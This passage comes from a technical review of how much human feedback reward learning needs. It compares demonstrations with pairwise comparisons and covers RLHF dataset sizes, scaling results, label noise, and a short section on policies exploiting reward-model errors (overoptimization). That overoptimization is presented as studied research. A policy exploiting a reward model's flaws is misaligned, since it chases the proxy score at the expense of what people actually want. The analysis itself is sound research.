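| Half Cheetah | 4,960 ± 574 | 5,020 ± 555 | 5,650 ± 386 | 1,540 ± 374 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 ± 2 | 580 ± 199 | 670 ± 116 | 1 ± 163 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 ± 20 | −34 ± 26 | −140 ± 50 | −1,720 ± 548 |
| Ant | 1,510 ± 491 | 3,000 ± 390 | 2,630 ± 322 | −766 ± 216 |

With LEOPARD, the mixture scored higher than comparisons alone on every task, but the difference was clear only on Cliff Walking. In that task, a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and a run lasts 250 steps, so the score of −252 for comparisons alone suggests that those robots almost never reached it. The mixture scored higher than demonstrations alone on two tasks and lower on two. The largest of these differences relative to its uncertainty was on Lunar Lander, where demonstrations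 alone scored about 1.9 standard errors higher. Brown and colleagues conclude that combining feedback often helps, but these results don't show that it beats demonstrations alone.

The experiment also can't show whether one demonstration is worth more than one comparison, because Brown and colleagues chose the amounts of each based on how well LEOPARD performed with them. The Cliff Walking scores leave out runs with very large losses, which removed three of the 16 runs with demonstrations alone, two with the mixture and seven with the sequential method.

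Learning from both together did far better than learning in sequence. Part of the advantage may come from the rankings of demonstrations, which the sequential method couldn't use. But the sequential method also did much worse than its first stage alone, which scored up to 849 ± 102 on Cliff Walking and 1,780 ± 399 on Ant with the full set of demonstrations and no comparisons. The sequential method replaced half of those demonstrations with a later round of comparisons, and Brown and colleagues suggest that a model trained in sequence can forget what it learned from the demonstrations.

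LEOPARD can also use demonstrations of what to avoid. Combining these with good demonstrations gave the best score on Cliff Walking, 883 ± 79, but on Ant the same combination scored only 754 ± 339.

### Starting from a copied policy

Demonstrations can also reduce the number of comparisons needed by leaving fewer policies worth comparing. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) analyses a method called BRIDGE that does this. BRIDGE first trains a policy to imitate the expert and estimates how the environment works. It then keeps only the policies whose distribution of runs is within a set Hellinger distance of the imitating policy's, and collects comparisons between them. This distance limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations.

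Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the total reward lost over $T$ rounds of comparison. Ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$\sqrt{T\log\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}},$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest situation and action that the expert ever visits. With 100 rounds and $\gamma_{\min}=0.1$, the bound is about 25 for 10 demonstrations and 4 for 1,000.

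Most of that improvement comes from copying. If the learner never asked for comparisons and used any policy near the copy, its loss over $T$ rounds would be of order $T/\sqrt n$. For 1,000 demonstrations and 100 rounds, this is 3.16, while the first term of the bound is 3.09. With only 10 demonstrations, the figures are 31.6 and 15.5. Under this bound, comparisons therefore help noticeably only when there are at least roughly as many rounds as demonstrations. The bound also assumes that the expert is optimal, so it doesn't cover improving on a flawed expert, which may be the best reason to add comparisons.

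The theorem's allowed distance is far too large to be useful with small datasets. For a problem with five states, four actions and eight steps, and a 5% chance of failure, it stays above 1, the largest possible Hellinger distance, until there are more than 100,000 demonstrations. With fewer, the rule excludes no policies. Macuglia and colleagues used two demonstrations in their experiment on a problem of this size, so BRIDGE could only narrow the search by using a much smaller distance.

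The other experiments used 10 demonstrations for a small grid, 20 for a simulated two-jointed arm and 30 for a four-legged robot. Across 20 runs of each, BRIDGE had a lower average cumulative loss than either copying the demonstrations alone or a method that learned from comparisons. For the arm and the four-legged robot, the comparison method also benefited from the demonstrations, because both it and BRIDGE chose from policies made by adding noise to the copied policy. These experiments therefore test whether narrowing that set of policies further helps, not how many comparisons a demonstration replaces.

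A separate test on the grid shows how errors in the demonstrations limit this narrowing. Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones and measured the share of candidate policies that remained, averaged over 100 runs (± as reported):

| Demonstrations | No errors | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% ± 0.3 | 99.9% ± 0.3 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
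| 40 | 58.5% ± 16.3 | 80.4% ± 14.3 | 95.3% ± 5.8 |
| 80 | 28.9% ± 17.1 | 66.3% ± 16.3 | 92.0% ± 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.0% ± 4.8 | 65.6% ± 10.0 | 95.4% ± 3.3 |

When the demonstrations had no errors, using a hundred times as many reduced the set by a factor of 12, close to the factor of 10 that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate predicts. When 10% of the actions were random, going from 80 to 1,000 demonstrations made almost no difference.

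### Comparisons without a judge

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, October 2026) uses demonstrations to generate comparisons, so no person has to judge the clips. The method, PGPG, measures how far each of the robot's runs gets through the stages of a demonstration. Given two clips, it labels the one that makes more progress as preferred, and it discards pairs whose progress is too close.

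They started with simulated robots that already succeeded about 40% of the time, collected 500 more runs per task and fine-tuned the policies on the resulting comparisons. They also varied how many demonstrations they included in the fine-tuning data. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds, with the variation reported between them:

| Demonstrations | Lifting a cube | Placing a can | Fitting a nut on a rod |
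|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.0 ± 7.2 | 42.7 ± 1.2 | 39.3 ± 3.1 |
| 0 | 32.7 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 6.4 | 51.3 ± 5.0 |
| 40 | 95.3 ± 1.2 | 88.0 ± 4.0 | 56.7 ± 6.1 |
| 120 | 96.7 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 4.6 | 72.0 ± 7.2 |

Forty demonstrations were enough for the two easier tasks, while the nut task, which requires more precision, benefited from 120. The results in the row for 0 still depend on demonstrations, because PGPG used a fixed set of them to label the clips. When Luu and colleagues varied the size of that set, success on the cube and nut tasks rose quickly from 1 to 10 demonstrations and levelled off after 10 to 20.

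PGPG was also tested on a large pretrained robot model, fine-tuned on ten household tasks with five demonstrations and 20 of the robot's own runs per task. PGPG turned these into 47,878 comparisons and raised the average success rate from 50.5% to 72.1% (± 1.1). Copying the demonstrations and the robot's successful runs raised it to only 64.8% (± 2.8), even though that method required knowing which runs had succeeded.

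The 47,878 labels contain no new human judgements, so they can't correct mistakes in the demonstrations. They help because the robot's own runs include many ways of falling short of the demonstrations. Counting the labels as ordinary comparisons would make the dataset look very large, although people supplied only 50 demonstrations.

### Simulated judges and human time

In most of these experiments, a program with access to the true reward makes the comparisons. Brown and colleagues' program follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as do the simulated people in the first DemPref experiments. This favours the learner, because it assumes the same model and the comparisons have none of the biases and lapses of attention described earlier.

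LEOPARD's simulated judges are also much more reliable than "noisy" suggests. A Half Cheetah score of 5,650 over 1,000 steps is about 181 for a 32-step clip. If another clip scores 10% less, the gap is 18, and the simulated judge picks the worse clip about once in 70 million comparisons. In Macuglia and colleagues' experiments with an arm and a four-legged robot, the run with the higher true reward always wins the comparison. Neither set of experiments tests how well the methods handle the mistakes people make.

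The experiments support the prediction that demonstrations are most useful early in learning, and the grid test gives some support to the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for narrowing a set of policies. They don't test most of the other predictions. None varies the number of weights or the range of the reward on its own, so they can't confirm that the data needed grows in proportion to $d$ or exponentially with the reward range. They also don't measure how the loss grows as coverage gets worse.

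None of these studies gives demonstrations and comparisons equal human time or cost. Palan and colleagues come closest to measuring human time. They estimate that training the arm takes about 30 minutes of it, but they don't divide this between demonstrations and comparisons. For a fair test, researchers could give each person half an hour with each method, including practice and waiting, and then compare the results by true reward or by the person's verdict.

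Bıyık and colleagues include a cost in DemPref's rule for when to stop asking questions. The robot stops when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. Someone still has to decide how much information a minute of human time is worth. In their main test of this rule, the cost measured how hard a question might be to interpret and did not include the time it took to answer.

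## How much data reward models use in practice

Developers have trained successful reward models for chatbots on from about 7,000 to 26 million comparisons. For a reward with 4,096 weights, the linear bound gave 10.6 million comparisons for a small reward range and 9.3 billion for a larger one. Most of the gap between the bound and practice disappears if the calculation uses how often real labellers agree and requires only a correct ranking.

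### From hundreds of comparisons to millions

The first datasets were small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In 2020, OpenAI trained a summarisation model on 64,000 pairs. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. By the earlier calculation, these rankings are equivalent to between 125,000 and 400,000 independent comparisons. Meta used 2.9 million examples for Llama 2 in 2023, and its reward model was still improving at that size, according to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024).

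A much smaller dataset later produced a better reward model than the large ones had. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge most of their pairs and kept 7,118, of which 6,766 were for training. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on these comparisons and on numerical ratings of the same answers scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of about 3,000 comparisons. In October 2024 it ranked above more than 140 other models. The best model trained on the comparisons alone scored 92.7%.

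### Labels that no person gave

The largest recent datasets contain few deliberate human comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40 million pairs from public sources. People labelled a small part of the pool, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human labels as examples. Reward models trained on these labels helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

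Liu and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or at most 2% of the training set. The true number may be nearer 100,000, since they also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months. In a test of the first round, human filtering of new pairs raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering with language models alone. Annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 when they followed the full checking procedure.

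In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million pairs from answers on the StackExchange forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The human judgements came from these votes, so nobody had to compare the two answers directly.

Reward models from 2026 often use much smaller selections from public datasets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes training on 130,000 examples. *EnGRICH* (2026), *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) are about generative reward models, which write out an evaluation before giving a verdict.

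| Source | Training data | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | 6,766 pairs | Usually three to five people per pair |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 15 million pairs | Forum votes |
| Liu and colleagues | 26 million pairs | Mostly language models and reward models |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | 130,000 examples | Mostly public datasets, including one that a language model labelled |
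| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 pairs | Public datasets, with critiques based on human ones for 12,000 pairs |
| *RightDiff* | 50,000 pairs, then 5,000 for reinforcement learning | Public datasets with human and automatic labels |
| *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* | 20,000 pairs, 10,000 single-criterion examples, then 5,000 pairs for reinforcement learning | The same public datasets, minus pairs where a language model disagreed with the label |

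Some of these labels don't require a judge. For example, one of the public datasets behind the last two rows contains pairs of programs in which one version has a deliberately inserted bug.

*RightDiff* reserves for reinforcement learning 5,000 pairs that the partly trained model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This resembles the advice to compare options that are close in reward, but people might find these pairs easy to judge even though the model's answers vary.

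### What another doubling buys

Shen and colleagues trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of four public datasets. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose slowly with the amount of training data, and larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. The next table lists their results with others, including two collections from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

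| Training data | Change in size | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | Each doubling, up to 65,000 pairs | +1.1% on held-out pairs |
| SafeRLHF, the steepest of Shen and colleagues' four | Each doubling | +2.4% to 4.7% on held-out pairs |
| Chatbot Arena | 55,000 to 100,000 votes | 67.1 to 69.4 on human votes from the same site, 62.5 to 61.7 on average over seven tests |
| Liu and colleagues, uncurated | 12 million pairs added | Almost none |
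| Liu and colleagues, curated | 290,000 to 26 million pairs | From above 73.3 to 86.1 on average over six tests |

The comparison in the last row is rough because the smaller figure comes from an early version of the dataset. After training on 290,000 pairs, Liu and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model already scored higher than the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters and averages 73.3 on those six tests. Going from 290,000 to 26 million pairs takes about 6.5 doublings, so each doubling added at most about two points on average.

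More data from one source doesn't reliably improve scores on tests from another. Shen and colleagues found that extra data often left RewardBench scores unchanged and sometimes lowered them, and that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF could beat 140,000 from another dataset. When Liu and colleagues combined nearly all the popular public datasets, the resulting model averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the model trained on the best single dataset. Wang, Lin and colleagues used 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and got scores of 76.7, 66.1 and 59.5 on the same benchmark. At two points per doubling, closing the 17-point gap between the best and worst forum would take more than 300 times the data, if more data could close it at all.

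*WorldPM* also shows that the effect of more data depends on what a test measures. As the training data grew towards 15 million pairs, the loss fell as a power law on tests with deliberately flawed answers. On mathematics, code and factual questions, it fell consistently only for the largest model, with 72 billion parameters. On tests of people's or language models' subjective preferences, it didn't keep falling for any model, and sometimes it rose. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect a mismatch between their models, which relied less on length and formatting as training went on, and some of the judges who labelled the tests, who favoured longer answers.

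### Why thousands can be enough

Labelling 10.6 million pairs would take almost 70 years at the pace of Liu and colleagues' annotators. Several features of the bound make its figures too large for this purpose, and researchers have measured only some of these features.

The largest reduction comes from the reward range. The bound assumes that every comparison is as lopsided as possible, but real labellers often disagree. If people prefer one of two answers with probability $p$, two independent labellers agree with probability

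$$p^2+(1-p)^2=1-2p(1-p).$$

Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73% for InstructGPT's labellers. If $p$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the first of two responses, this rate implies that $p(1-p)$ averages 0.135, about half of its maximum of 0.25. With a reward range parameter of $LB=5$, the printed bound uses a value of 0.0066 for $p(1-p)$.

Large-sample theory, which has no unknown constant, gives $d/(0.135\,\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, or about 3 million for 4,096 weights and an error of 0.1. This estimate replaces both earlier figures. The calculation uses a measured agreement rate, but it also assumes that labellers disagree only because of Bradley–Terry noise. If some click at random, each label carries less information about the reward. The average can also hide features on which nearly every choice is obvious.

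A reward model that only needs to rank answers can tolerate a larger error. If every pair were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean a reward gap of about 1.65. An estimate with a standard error of 1 would order such a pair correctly about 95% of the time. Accepting that error reduces the requirement a hundredfold, to about 30,000 comparisons, but the model would still often misorder pairs with smaller reward gaps.

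A few thousand comparisons can be enough for a reward model to do well on an easier benchmark but not on harder ones. Liu and colleagues tested the reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which was trained on about that many, on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. It scored 93.9% on RewardBench but 64.2% on human votes from Chatbot Arena. On pairs where the worse answer had the more attractive style, it scored 47.8%, slightly below chance.

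That model had fewer than 30,000 training pairs, and fewer even than the 8,192 features in its last layer. Unless some pairs duplicate one another's features, a linear reward with that many free weights could fit every label, right or wrong. The number of weights therefore can't explain why the model works.

The usual explanation is that a language model has already learned features in pretraining that separate helpful answers from unhelpful ones, so the comparisons may only need to determine how the reward depends on a few directions among thousands. If 500 directions mattered, the same rough formula would give about 3,700 comparisons.

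Three results make this plausible, though none measures the number of directions. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on forum votes and then on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2. In one test it detected flawed answers 86.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for a model trained without forum votes on 800,000 other pairs. On human votes, the model trained on 800,000 pairs scored higher, 66.2% to 64.9%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for images and text with only a linear layer trained on top of a frozen pretrained model. It learned more from automatically altered captions and images than from the same number of pairs in a curated preference dataset, which suggests that the pretrained model already contained useful features. *Reviving The Classics* reports good results from treating the last layer as a logistic regression and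 choosing the pairs most informative about its weights.

| Assumption | Comparisons for 4,096 weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Printed bound, $LB=1$ or $LB=5$ | 10.6 million or 9.3 billion | Proof, with the unknown constant set to 1 |
| Labellers agree 73% of the time | 3 million | Measured agreement, assumed choice model |
| Error of 1 instead of 0.1 | 30,000 | Calculation, with separate evidence that some benchmarks are easy |
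| Only 500 directions matter | 3,700 | Conjecture |

No one has measured the constant for reward models. It may matter most in the last two rows, because the large-sample formula is optimistic with only about seven comparisons per weight. Choosing different pairs could reduce the data requirement further, but not by much on average, since $p(1-p)$ is already more than half its maximum. Better coverage of neglected features could matter far more.

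### Length first, quality later

*WorldPM* shows in detail what happens when two features vary together in the data. Forum users tend to vote for longer answers, so length predicts the winner fairly well. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of the others. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

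A model that scored answers only by length would get every pair in the first group right and every pair in the second wrong. To separate quality from length, the model needs the less common pairs in which the shorter answer won. This is the same coverage problem as in the example with length and politeness, except that here the data contain the necessary comparisons. Average accuracy is high long before the model has learned enough from them.

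### Choosing from more answers

Optimizing a policy more strongly against a reward model also exploits more of the model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed reward model in place of human judges to supply the true reward. The true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, and later fell. They also varied the amount of training data but found no simple law for its effect.

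Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for that law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and smaller models learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. For every dataset size, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest true reward reached with any number of candidates. With error-free labels, this peak grew almost exactly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

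Their theory starts from a simple selection problem. Suppose the rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about the rest. The learner therefore can't expect to do better than the best of $2M$ draws, and its gain over an average answer is at most

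$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)},$$

if every answer is suitable for every prompt. For 600 comparisons the limit is 3.8 standard deviations, and for 300,000 it is 5.2. Doubling the first figure would take about a trillion comparisons.

The theory also implies a limit on how hard to search. A policy's largest useful divergence grows with $\log M$. Picking the best of $N$ answers has a divergence of about $\ln N-1$, so ten times as many comparisons support a choice among about ten times as many answers. The earlier $1/\sqrt n$ bounds are more favourable because they assume shared features.

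The experiment is better evidence for the slow growth than for this explanation. The test answers were all responses to new prompts, but in the theory, comparisons give no information about answers they don't include. The small models must have generalised from features, which the theory leaves out. The exact curve is also uncertain. For the smallest model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. Both fitted much better than $\sqrt M$ or $M$.

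The number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of comparisons grew too. The results therefore don't show whether another 1,000 comparisons should go to new prompts or to more answers to existing ones.

All the answers in this experiment came from one fixed model. In real training, the policy changes and can produce answers unlike any that people have judged. For this reason, Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using its latest chat models. In the earlier summarisation experiment, fresh pairs worked better than fixed ones, but they also came with more labels, so the result doesn't show how quickly old comparisons become less useful.

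### When labellers disagree

Disagreement between labellers also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach on held-out choices, however much training data it has. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, even a model that always predicts the more popular answer would match a single labeller only 73% to 84% of the time. The figure is highest if every pair is equally hard, and lowest if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

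Random errors are less harmful, but their effect can be larger than it looks. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, found that models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and concluded that the datasets are very robust to noise. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that falls from 75% to 70% keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a fifth of its advantage over guessing, and one that falls from 70% to 55% keeps 79% but loses three quarters of that advantage.

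Random label flips, like random clicks, shrink the apparent gap between two answers. For closely matched answers, flipping 30% of labels leaves 16% of the information, so a learner needs about six times as many labels for the same precision. As expected, Shen and colleagues saw the predicted probabilities move towards one half when they added noise.

Many developers discard comparisons on which annotators disagree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.489 for its raw judgements, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then removed pairs whose judgements were widely spread or evenly balanced. This raised kappa to 0.878 and removed about 30% of the pairs. The annotators didn't agree any more than before, so the filtered data makes their preferences look more decisive than they were. That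 may help a model rank answers, but it distorts the sizes of the gaps between them.

Close calls are common in other datasets. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four judgements each, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. After long texts were removed, 26% of the judgements were ties. Standard training on comparisons drops ties, although a tie is good evidence that two rewards are close.

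Some disagreement is error, which better working methods can reduce. Liu and colleagues relabelled their verified pairs in several ways. People working without language models matched the verified label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models guided by similar human-labelled examples matched it on 93% and 84%. People had made the verified labels with the help of such tools, so the models' higher agreement doesn't show that they are better at judging matters of taste.

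When people's preferences differ, more labels don't produce a reward that suits everyone. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a single reward model learns a mild preference for short answers. With a million more comparisons, the model would estimate that average preference more precisely, but it would still favor short answers for the 40% who prefer long ones.

### Rewards from demonstrated answers

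Demonstrations can also train a reward model for text. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) pair each demonstrated answer with the current policy's answer to the same prompt and train a reward model to score the demonstrated answer higher. They then train the policy on that reward, generate new answers and repeat. The policy can keep producing answers to compare with the same demonstrations, so the number of pairs can grow without further human work.

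The first experiment used 10,000 demonstrated summaries. The method started with a one-billion-parameter model trained to imitate these summaries and raised that model's win rate against the demonstrator from 24% to 33%, as judged by a language model. The reward model also became better at predicting people's choices between summaries, although it was not trained on any of those choices.

But the demonstrator was itself a language model, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, so its 10,000 demonstrations already contained information from those comparisons. The result doesn't show that 10,000 human-written summaries would work as well.

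The second experiment used UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT generated, and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench before training and after two rounds:

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% |
| Difficult chat | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.8% |

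The fall in safety is consistent with a weakness of the method. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes a demonstration from the current model's answer, which may not be what people care about. If few demonstrations involve refusing a harmful request, the pairs contain little information about when to refuse.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on comparisons for the same test, but Liu and colleagues list a comparison-trained Mistral model of the same size at 80.9% on RewardBench, 11 points higher. This is only a rough reference. The two models differ in their data and training as well as their kind of feedback, so the gap doesn't measure how many comparisons would replace one demonstration.

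The paper's theory doesn't give that number either. Its Lemma 1 uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in a reward's average fit over $n$ demonstrations, and the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The constant includes the largest possible surprise (negative log-probability) of a whole answer, which is large for text. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the starting model gives every answer a log-probability of at least −100, then 10,000 demonstrations determine the average fit only to within about 1.5. Like the linear program's bound for comparisons, the lemma holds only for a reward fixed before anyone sees the data.
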